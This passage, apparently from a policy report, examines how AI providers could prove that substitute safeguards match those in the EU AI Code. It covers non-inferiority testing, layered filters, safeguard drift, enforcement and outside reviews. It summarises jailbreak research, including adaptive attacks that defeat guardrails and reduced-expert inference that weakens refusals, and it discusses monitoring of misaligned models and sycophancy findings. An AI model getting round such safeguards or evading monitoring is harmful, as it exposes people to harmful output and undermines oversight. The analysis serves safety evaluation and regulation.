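A gap analysis starts by comparing documents, and the public can usually compare only a company's published documents with the Code. METR's example Framework shows a limit of this method. Its security section condenses the Code's 25 objectives into 23 lines and leaves the developer to fill in the measures. A reader checking it against Appendix 4 would find a line for each objective, but the section does not commit the developer to any particular control.

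The comparison can also make a company look worse than it is. A company may check its employees' backgrounds without saying so publicly, because a detailed account of its security would help attackers. A reader would then record a gap where none exists.

Documents are better evidence of what a company has promised, and a close reading can reveal weak promises. In METR's example, the developer commits to security measures that uphold the objectives "and/or industry best practices". A company that used this wording could follow industry practice and neglect one of the objectives, which Measure 6.2 does not allow. The AI Office could use such a finding to decide what to ask about, but it would still need logs and test results to find out whether the controls exist and work.

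Readers may also disagree about whether two differently worded measures match. For example, counting "limits on staff access" as a match for "background checks" removes a gap from the comparison. Two people should make the comparison separately and then discuss any disagreements. Even if they agree on every match, they have shown only that the documents correspond.

### How broad should an objective be?

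METR's condensed list also broadens one of the objectives. The Code's objective is to protect the weights from insider threats "attempting to gain work-related access", such as a spy who applies for a job, and the listed measure is background checks. METR's version covers insider threats in general. A company could pursue this broader objective by giving very few employees access to the weights, without checking anyone's background. Fewer people could then steal the model, but the company could still hire a spy as one of them.

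The breadth of the objective can decide the result before anyone has gathered evidence. The table shows which of three substitutes for a removable-media policy could pass under different objectives:

| Objective | Blocked USB ports | Better email filter | Cap on data leaving the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a written policy on removable media | No | No | No |
| Reduce the risk of malware and theft through portable devices | Yes | No | No |
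| Reduce the risk of malware and theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No substitute can meet the narrowest objective, because it only restates the measure. A company could meet the broadest one by replacing the policy with an email filter, even if it left its USB ports open.

To decide how broadly to state the objective, the provider can imagine dropping the recommended measure without replacing it. If the provider would still meet the objective, the objective is probably too broad. For example, a company with guards, encryption and a good security team could claim to "keep the model secure" without doing anything about portable devices. The provider should then imagine a different method that plainly deals with the same threat. If that method would fail to meet the objective only because it differs from the recommended measure, the objective is too narrow.

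A company can sometimes drop a measure safely because the threat it addresses does not exist. For example, a provider whose computers have no ports or wireless connections for portable devices has little use for a policy on them. The provider should then argue, with evidence, that the measure is unnecessary, rather than claim to have found an equivalent.

Companies have a reasonable argument for broad objectives. In recital (i), signatories recognise that they should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A company that spends less on securing removable media can spend more on a larger danger, which may make its model safer. But nobody can say how much extra protection against phishing makes up for an open USB port, so the company could defend almost any trade. Measure 6.2 avoids this problem by requiring an alternative to achieve the objective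 of the specific measure it replaces, while the Security Goal covers the company's defences as a whole.

In areas other than security, providers often have to write the objectives themselves, and they have an incentive to write broad ones. The AI Office could remove much of this incentive by publishing a one-sentence objective for each measure that companies are likely to replace. It could also mark the requirements that have no acceptable substitute, as PCI DSS does. Independent evaluation would be an obvious candidate once there are enough qualified evaluators.

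## When do test results prove two safeguards equivalent?

Suppose a code recommends a filter, but a provider wants to use its own. Suppose also that the recommended filter misses 20 of 1,000 harmful requests in tests, and the provider's filter misses 24 of another 1,000. The provider runs a standard statistical test, finds no significant difference between the miss rates of 2% and 2.4%, and tells the AI Office that the two filters are equivalent.

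The test doesn't support that claim. A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if both filters were equally good. Four extra misses would be unsurprising in that case, but also if the alternative were a full percentage point worse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. A provider could therefore make a non-significant result more likely by testing less.

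A non-significant result can still leave room for a large difference between two AI safeguards. *OSGuard* (2026) tested language models as guardrails for AI agents that operate computers. GPT 5.1 was 3.1 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, plus or minus 6.2 points. The difference is not significant, yet Claude could be about 9 points worse. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) calls two guard models "statistically indistinguishable" on one dataset because the *p*-value was 0.076, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This describes the test correctly, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the models perform equally well.

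### Non-inferiority testing

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler new treatment works about as well as the existing one. They use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that will still count as equivalent. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments, and the new one passes only if the interval excludes any shortfall larger than the margin. A small trial produces a wide interval, so under this test, too little testing makes the new treatment less likely to pass.

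For example, the CAP-IT trial compared lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic with the usual ones in children with pneumonia. The researchers set a margin of 8 percentage points. The main result differed by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The whole interval was within the margin, so the treatment passed. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes this trial to explain the margin in its own equivalence tests of an AI detector.

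The two filters can go through the same test. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the miss rates of the recommended filter and the alternative, and each filter receives *n* requests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is approximately

(*p₂* − *p₁*) + 1.645 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*].

With 1,000 requests each, this gives 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.66 ≈ 1.5 points. If the margin is 1 point, the provider has not shown equivalence. More requests at the same miss rates change the result:

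| Requests per filter | Misses | Upper bound on the difference | Within a 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 and 24 | 1.48 points | No |
| 10,000 | 200 and 240 | 0.74 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 400 and 480 | 0.64 points | Yes |

With 20,000 requests, an ordinary significance test would also show that the alternative is worse (*p* ≈ 0.006). The two results are compatible because the alternative is almost certainly worse, but almost certainly by less than 1 point. A code that allows no shortfall in effect requires the provider to prove that the alternative is better than the original.

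The provider could also send the same 1,000 requests to both filters. Suppose 16 requests get past both, 4 get past only the recommended filter and 8 get past only the alternative. The shared misses cancel out, and the usual approximation now gives an upper bound of 0.97 points, just inside the margin. Tango's method, which is designed for paired results, gives 1.06, just outside it. The provider therefore has to choose both its margin and its statistical method before it sees the results.

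*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared ways of calculating intervals for small AI evaluations and found that the standard Jeffreys and Wilson intervals did best on simulated pass-or-fail results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, showed how evaluators can also estimate the difficulty of each test item in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026).

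### Who should set the margin?

With a margin of 1 percentage point, a filter that misses 3% of harmful requests could count as equivalent to one that misses 2%, even though it lets through 50% more. If attackers send 100,000 harmful requests a year, that is 1,000 more answers. Statistics can't determine whether this is tolerable, because that depends on whether the answers help people write spam or grow pathogens.

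The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires companies to fix the margin in advance. It strongly discourages later changes because a company would struggle to show that the data had not influenced them. Without such a rule, the provider in the example could see an upper bound of 1.48 points and then claim that it had always considered 1.5 points acceptable.

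Companies also have a financial reason to choose a wide margin from the start, because it requires a smaller test. If both filters really miss 2% of requests, the provider needs about 2,400 requests per filter for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 percentage point, and about 240,000 with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. The agency says that if no feasible trial could rule out a meaningful loss, the company should admit this and not pick an "arbitrary achievable margin". *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials. It found that margins did not, on average, protect against a loss of effect.

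Drug regulators distinguish two kinds of margin. Meeting the first shows only that the new drug is better than a placebo. The second, usually narrower, is the largest loss of effectiveness that doctors and patients would accept. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, asked the US Food and Drug Administration to require only the first, because the second relies on a subjective and often poorly understood decision.

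Accepting any substitute that is better than nothing would be a poor rule for AI safeguards. Suppose a model answers 30% of harmful requests without a filter and 2% with the recommended one. A substitute that reduced the rate only to 25% could pass, given enough data to show the improvement. The European Medicines Agency makes the same point about drugs, saying that losing much of a treatment's benefit is not acceptable just because the benefit was large.

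The agency also refuses to widen a margin because a company expects its drug to have other advantages, such as convenience. Those can count once the company has demonstrated them. AI providers may be tempted to argue the same way, since the EU Code's recital on equal or superior outcomes favours alternatives that "achieve greater efficiency". Lower cost is a good reason to want a substitute, but it doesn't make an extra thousand dangerous answers less harmful.

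The AI Office is better placed than a provider to set the margin, as it is to set the acceptable level of risk. The provider could propose a figure and explain what it would mean in real use, and the Office could approve it before testing. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops a way to report the margin that the data support, even when nobody fixed one in advance. Readers could then apply their own standards, but someone would still have to decide whether a margin of, say, 1.5 points is acceptable.

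### Tests that make safeguards look alike

If both filters receive only crude requests that any filter would catch, neither will miss any, and the alternative will pass however bad it is. Medical researchers call a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity. *Through the looking glass* explains that assay sensitivity matters more in non-inferiority trials because running one badly may make it succeed, whereas a badly run trial meant to prove a drug superior will probably fail, which alerts the researchers.

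In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes a related argument about attacks on AI models. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to one-ninth of what they were. If the attack works on 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way. A test can therefore be too hard, as well as too easy, to tell two safeguards apart.

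In medical trials, the best remedy is to add a third group that receives a placebo, but this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. AI providers rarely have this problem because they can run the model without a filter in a secure environment. They can also test a deliberately weakened copy of the recommended filter. If the test can't distinguish the weakened copy from the original, it can't show that the alternative is equivalent.

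Treatments also look more alike when patients switch between them. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An AI provider could make the same mistake by leaving the old filter running behind the new one and crediting the new filter with requests that the old one blocked.

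Even a sensitive test proves little if the recommended measure doesn't work. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* says that equivalence comparisons assume a well-established standard treatment, and that showing that two experimental treatments are equivalent usually adds little knowledge. A provider that wants to replace an untested measure in an AI code should first compare that measure with no measure.

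### Equivalence studies of AI safeguards

No published study appears to have tested whether a company's substitute is equivalent to a safeguard that an AI safety code recommends. Most comparisons test only for differences. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) ran guardrails on the same 1,445 prompts to test which performed better. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) explains how to test security configurations for non-inferiority, but does not claim that any named models are equivalent.

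The nearest example comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Operators can run these models faster by using even fewer experts, but *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) found that this can weaken refusals. When a jailbreak prompt told the model not to refuse, using fewer experts raised the share of harmful requests answered by 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points on three of nine models. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

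The remedy uses all the normally selected experts for the prompt and the first eight pieces of the answer, then switches to fewer. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and tested the remedy on 889 new requests, with a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points. Harmful answers were 0.6 to 2.6 points more common with the remedy than in the original models, and the remedy was non-inferior on two of the three models.

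Two details limit what a regulator could conclude from a result like this. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the requests in a different order, the results changed by up to 2.75 points. That variation would have made a much narrower margin hard to test, but it doesn't show that a 3-point margin is safe. In the main tests, one of the original models answered 46.6% of harmful requests under the same jailbreak, so a substitute could be non-inferior to that model and still answer almost half of them.

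In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied equivalence tests to scaffolds, the software that connects a model to tools or divides its work into steps. He preregistered a 2-point equivalence margin, a practice he describes as almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation, and scored 60,112 responses from six models. On average, two scaffolds were equivalent to using the model directly. A third, which splits a question into parts, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points.

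The averages hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scoring method also mattered, since a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

An average can also hide a weakness in a filter. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test requests are in English and 100 are in less common languages. The recommended filter misses 18 of the English requests and 2 of the others. The alternative misses 12 in each group. Its total is still 24, but it misses 12% of requests in the less common languages, and attackers can choose which language to use. A provider should therefore set a margin for each important group of requests, even though this requires more testing.

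### Safeguards that work in layers

Providers usually combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second safeguard misses half of what the first lets through, 5% get past both. Each safeguard still misses 10% in either case, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

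Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that receive the same requests:

joint miss rate = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)],

where *p₁* and *p₂* are now the miss rates of the two layers and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With two 10% layers, this is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to produce the 5% figure.

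A substitute can therefore perform better than the original when tested alone, yet cause the combined system to miss more requests. Suppose the provider replaces its second layer with one that misses only 6% of requests, all of which the first layer also misses. If the old layers were independent, the joint miss rate rises from 1% to 6%, although the new layer would easily pass a one-to-one comparison with the old one.

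Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of safeguards on 560 harmful actions by AI agents. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. One of the judges combined with a list of fixed rules missed only 1.3%, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%.

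Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the system as a whole. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught no action that a group of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions caught two or three that each group had let through, at least when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. Counting referrals as catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, so a provider also needs to decide how to count them before testing.

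Software engineers have known for decades that separately built systems can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also describes a recent study in which combining programs from five AI models by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent.

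Safeguards may fail on the same harmful requests because they share weaknesses, or because some requests are hard for any safeguard to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards and could not separate the two causes. No pair's failures were clearly more correlated than those from two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. The cause matters less to a provider than the result, which is that testing layers one at a time underestimated how often they fail together in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

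The fairest test is to attack the complete system twice, once with the recommended measure and once with the substitute. Testing the complete system matters because large developers rely on several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth, the principle that safety should survive the failure of any one protection.

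### Drift through repeated substitution

Suppose a regulator accepts any filter whose miss rate is no more than 1 percentage point higher than that of the filter it replaces. The first filter misses 2% of harmful requests. If each replacement is 1 point worse than the last, the rate after five replacements is 7%. Every replacement was within the margin, but the provider now lets through three and a half times as many harmful requests as it did at the start.

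Medical researchers use the term biocreep for the loss of effectiveness that can build up when each new treatment is compared only with the previous one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, describes this risk for stents and artificial valves. It also discusses stents designed to dissolve in the body, which passed non-inferiority trials on early complications, but the long-term benefits that had justified accepting some loss turned out to be absent or reversed.

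With a one-sided 95% bound, a filter that is truly 1 point worse has about a 5% chance of passing a proper non-inferiority test. Smaller losses are more dangerous because they usually pass. In the test with 10,000 requests per filter, a filter that truly misses 2.4% has about an 89% chance of passing against one that misses 2%. Five successive losses of 0.4 points would double the miss rate from 2% to 4%.

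Comparing every new filter with the first one would prevent this, because no substitute could be more than 1 point worse than the original. *A victim of its own progress* recommends a similar solution for migraine drugs, with margins based on the original drug's placebo trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem by testing all the options in one trial. AI providers can easily keep a copy of the original filter to compare with new ones. They shouldn't reuse its old score, because attacks improve and a filter that once missed 2% of them may now miss far more.

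The EU Code lets a provider skip some checks on a new model that is similar to a reference model, but its conditions for doing so prevent only part of this drift. They seem to rule out long chains of lightly checked models, but they allow differences in safeguards between the two models unless these could foreseeably cause a "material increase" in risk. A provider that changed its filter slightly with each release could argue that no single change was material. A full assessment might not catch the cumulative change either, because the provider has to show that the risk is acceptable under its own criteria, not that its filter is as good as it was five versions ago.

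The conditions also apply to whole models. A provider that replaces a filter on a model already in use must update its Model Report if the change materially undermines its case for release, but five small changes might each fall short of that threshold. The Code requires a changelog with each update. If providers recorded there how far each safeguard's performance had moved from its original level, the AI Office could see the drift. Security measures are less exposed to this drift because every substitute must meet the same written objective.

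### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations assume that the test requests resemble those the safeguard will face, but attackers change their methods to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against strong adaptive attacks, and none withstood them.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared fixed prompts with an attacker who had ten attempts at each harmful task:

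| | Success with fixed prompts | Success with an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The defence prevented about 71% of otherwise successful attacks with fixed prompts, but about 39% with the adaptive attacker. The difference in attack success rate between the undefended and defended models nevertheless grew from 24 to 29 percentage points, so the defence looks weaker when measured as a ratio and stronger when measured as a difference. A provider should specify in advance which of the two its margin uses.

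Repeated attempts explain much of the attacker's success. In a sample of 100 tasks, fixed prompts defeated the layered defence on 11, an attacker who retried without seeing the model's replies defeated it on 41, and a fully adaptive attacker defeated it on 48. Limiting how often a user can retry may therefore be as important as improving the filter.

A fixed test could still show which of two safeguards was better if adaptive attacks weakened every safeguard equally, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In the study of layered defences, the ranking stayed the same. But *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the best defences on fixed tests failed against up to half of adaptive attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a guard model cut the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3%, but a second type succeeded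 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. So two filters that perform equally against one attacker may perform very differently against another.

A fair comparison would give the same testers the same time, tools and number of attempts against each safeguard, and let them adapt their attacks to each. The EU Code already requires signatories to assess their safety mitigations under adversarial pressure, which is a step toward this kind of comparison.

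Such tests are expensive, and small ones prove little. Suppose adaptive attackers defeat each of two safeguards on 45 of 100 tasks, with a separate set of tasks for each. The observed rates are identical, but the upper bound on the difference is still about 12 percentage points. The provider would need about 1,200 tasks per safeguard to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, even if the two were equally good.

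Results can also become outdated quickly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack improved from one release to the next and then worsened, so a provider should repeat the comparison whenever it updates the model.

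## How are partial adopters treated, and what have outside checks found?

A company that has tested its substitute still has to convince the AI Office. How much it has to explain depends partly on what it has signed, because the Office treats signatories and non-signatories differently. Four months after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, no published decision appears to show which alternative means of compliance it considers adequate, so companies have to rely on its stated policy and its first requests for information. Outsiders have also checked some AI companies' safety claims, though not under the Code.

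### What signing changes

The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories keep to the Code. Non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The European Commission explains that the Office will know less about how they comply and "will typically need more detailed information", including about later changes to their models.

Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each retrain a model six months after release. The Code specifies when the signatory should update its Model Report, and the Office knows where in the report to look. The non-signatory has not agreed to any such schedule, so the Office may have to ask it what has changed.

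A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code only for that chapter's subject. This puts xAI between the full signatories and Meta:

| | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright (Article 53) | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means | Must show other adequate means |
| Systemic risk (Article 55) | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means |
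| Where the Office may ask for more | No subject in particular | Transparency and copyright | All the duties |

A signatory could also become a partial adopter without changing its practices. When the Code changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version. It has not explained how it would treat a company that stayed with the old version.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, signed the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025. It complained at the time that the copyright rules went too far and that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. On systemic risk it has the same status as any other signatory. It doesn't appear to have published an account of the "alternative adequate means" that the European Commission expects from it on transparency and copyright.

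According to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), xAI planned to add invisible watermarks to text from its Grok models from 7 November, citing the AI Act. The Act's rules on marking AI-generated content are separate from Article 53, so a watermark doesn't show that xAI has an adequate copyright policy or has summarised its training data.

Meta declined to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Two other large developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also missing from the Commission's list, although their duties depend on whether they place models on the EU market.

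Meta took part, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. But in June, according to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its AI for federal review, and the US government was pressing it to do so.

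Neither fact shows how Meta meets Article 55, and Meta doesn't appear to have published an explanation. A general safety policy would not be enough, because a non-signatory has to connect its measures to the Act's duties. The question may soon become urgent. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent. The Act gives providers extra time only for older models, so if the model behind Muse is new to the EU market and poses systemic risk, Meta needs adequate means of compliance from the day of release.

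### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office's supervision very cooperative until then. He thinks the document, called a "Simple request for information", is less simple than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

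Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how providers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what providers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any recipients, so it isn't public whether xAI or Meta was among them.

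Some providers of advanced models received no request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. A provider's willingness to talk to the Commission may therefore matter as much as signing the code.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two providers publicly known to have received questions about safety, have both signed the whole Code. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, connects the requests to the two companies' security incidents that summer. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

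Signing has therefore not protected companies from questions after an incident. The Commission said non-signatories might receive more requests, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do because nobody has published the numbers.

Martino Lena lists the Office's main powers beyond asking questions: it can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Corrective measures can include taking a model off the market. Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. A provider that relies on its own measures may therefore avoid an evaluation by explaining them clearly. An inaccurate explanation could lead to a fine, because the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers as well as for breaches of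 the main duties.

According to Euractiv, a provider that ignores a first request gets a second and can be fined for ignoring that too. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced any fine under these rules or any formal finding against a provider of a general-purpose model.

It has few people for this work. The responsible unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and about 40 by late September, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 providers, so 36 people doing nothing else would mean between two and seven for each provider. This is far better than the meat inspectors' position, but each provider may release several models a year and must be able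 to explain every one.

Politicians and campaigners have pressed the Commission to do more. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, the research group The Future Society wrote to EU leaders with two other organisations and two members of the Parliament. They said that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use its stronger powers when answers to its requests are inadequate.

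### Has the Code become compulsory?

Some critics think the Code is voluntary only in name. When it appeared, lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry warned of a two-tier system in which signatories that fell short would be treated leniently for a year, while non-signatories would face legal risk immediately, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The warning was somewhat overstated, because the Commission could not fine anyone during that year. The year of leniency has also ended.

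The complaint is stronger if the AI Office expects non-signatories to meet the Code's objectives through measures of their own choosing, because the Act requires them only to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Mätzler summarises the Office's expectation as signing the Code "or complying with its three chapters another way", though this is a lawyer's paraphrase and not a legal test.

The Commission argues in its defence that an unfamiliar approach takes more work to check. Similarly, a tax office will probably ask more questions of someone who sends in a home-made spreadsheet than of someone who fills in the standard form. It asks them because the form is designed to be quick to check, not to punish anyone. The AI Office also has a good reason to prefer a standard approach, since its AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

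The Commission's argument justifies asking non-signatories more questions, but not holding them to a higher standard of safety. Two features of the system come close to imposing one. First, the Commission suggests a gap analysis against the Code's measures, which makes it tempting to treat every gap as a fault. Second, fines may be lower for a provider that has carried out commitments under the Code. A non-signatory with identical safeguards has made no such commitments, so it might pay more for the same breach, for a reason unrelated to how long its approach takes to check.

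Calling the Code "compulsory" is still too strong. Meta has stayed outside it for more than a year without any announced penalty under the Act, xAI has opted out of two chapters, and any signatory may withdraw. The Code is closer to a default that places a burden on providers who depart from it. That burden is reasonable if they only have to explain their measures properly, but not if the explanation has no chance of being accepted. The first published decision on a provider's alternative means should show which is the case, provided the Commission explains whether it compared those means with the Act or with the Code.

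### How companies scored on their White House commitments

The public can't read the answers that providers send to the AI Office, so most outside checks rely on what companies publish. The most systematic check covers eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. No law backed the commitments, and the White House created no system for monitoring them.

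In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence, which produced 480 scores. A company received a point only if its own documents, rather than news reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

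OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had made its commitments only five months before the cut-off.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, because about 53% of the final scores were positive and two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, one indicator is whether a company "advances privacy", and reasonable people can disagree about what counts. Anyone who compares a company's measures with a loosely worded code will have the same difficulty.

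Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits its other results. This commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could score 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each, so Amazon and Google, the only others above zero, had one each. The total is 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

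A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights well. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a detailed description of security measures could help a thief. Anthropic was the only company whose documents mentioned a programme against insider threats, but at least one of the others probably had one too.

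Other scores are too generous. The average score for watermarking was 92%, because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full marks. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

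This method's main weakness for partial adopters is that it has no category for substitutes. One indicator is whether a company offers bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws. A company that instead paid a permanent outside team to look for flaws would probably score zero on this indicator, even if the team found more than a bounty would. A low total can therefore mean that a company neglected its promises, kept them without publicizing it, or found other ways to achieve the same goals.

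Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state their goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months. The EU Code does part of this, but the public sees little of the reports it requires.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has been able to examine more than the published documents at one company, Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report in which it argued that the risks from its models were low. The report's purpose was similar to that of a Model Report under the EU Code, although it was not one. Part of it deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

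Anthropic's argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It then argues that the flaws it knows about should do little harm, and that a severe flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped its tests. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. In the worst case, where a model is misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

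In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

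A company could not use such a review to show that its safeguards are as good as the ones a code recommends, even though the review found the risk to be low. If the models were too weak to do great harm, the risk would have been low with worse safeguards too. An argument from limited ability also gets weaker with each more capable model, whereas a company will normally want to keep its substitute safeguards for years.

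The review also shows how misleading public documents can be. METR had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wang and colleagues' zeros for weight security may instead understate what companies do, since companies may do more than they publish. Outsiders with only the public documents can't tell whether those documents overstate or understate a company's safeguards.

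Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report, so they could not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or stopped METR from publishing it, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

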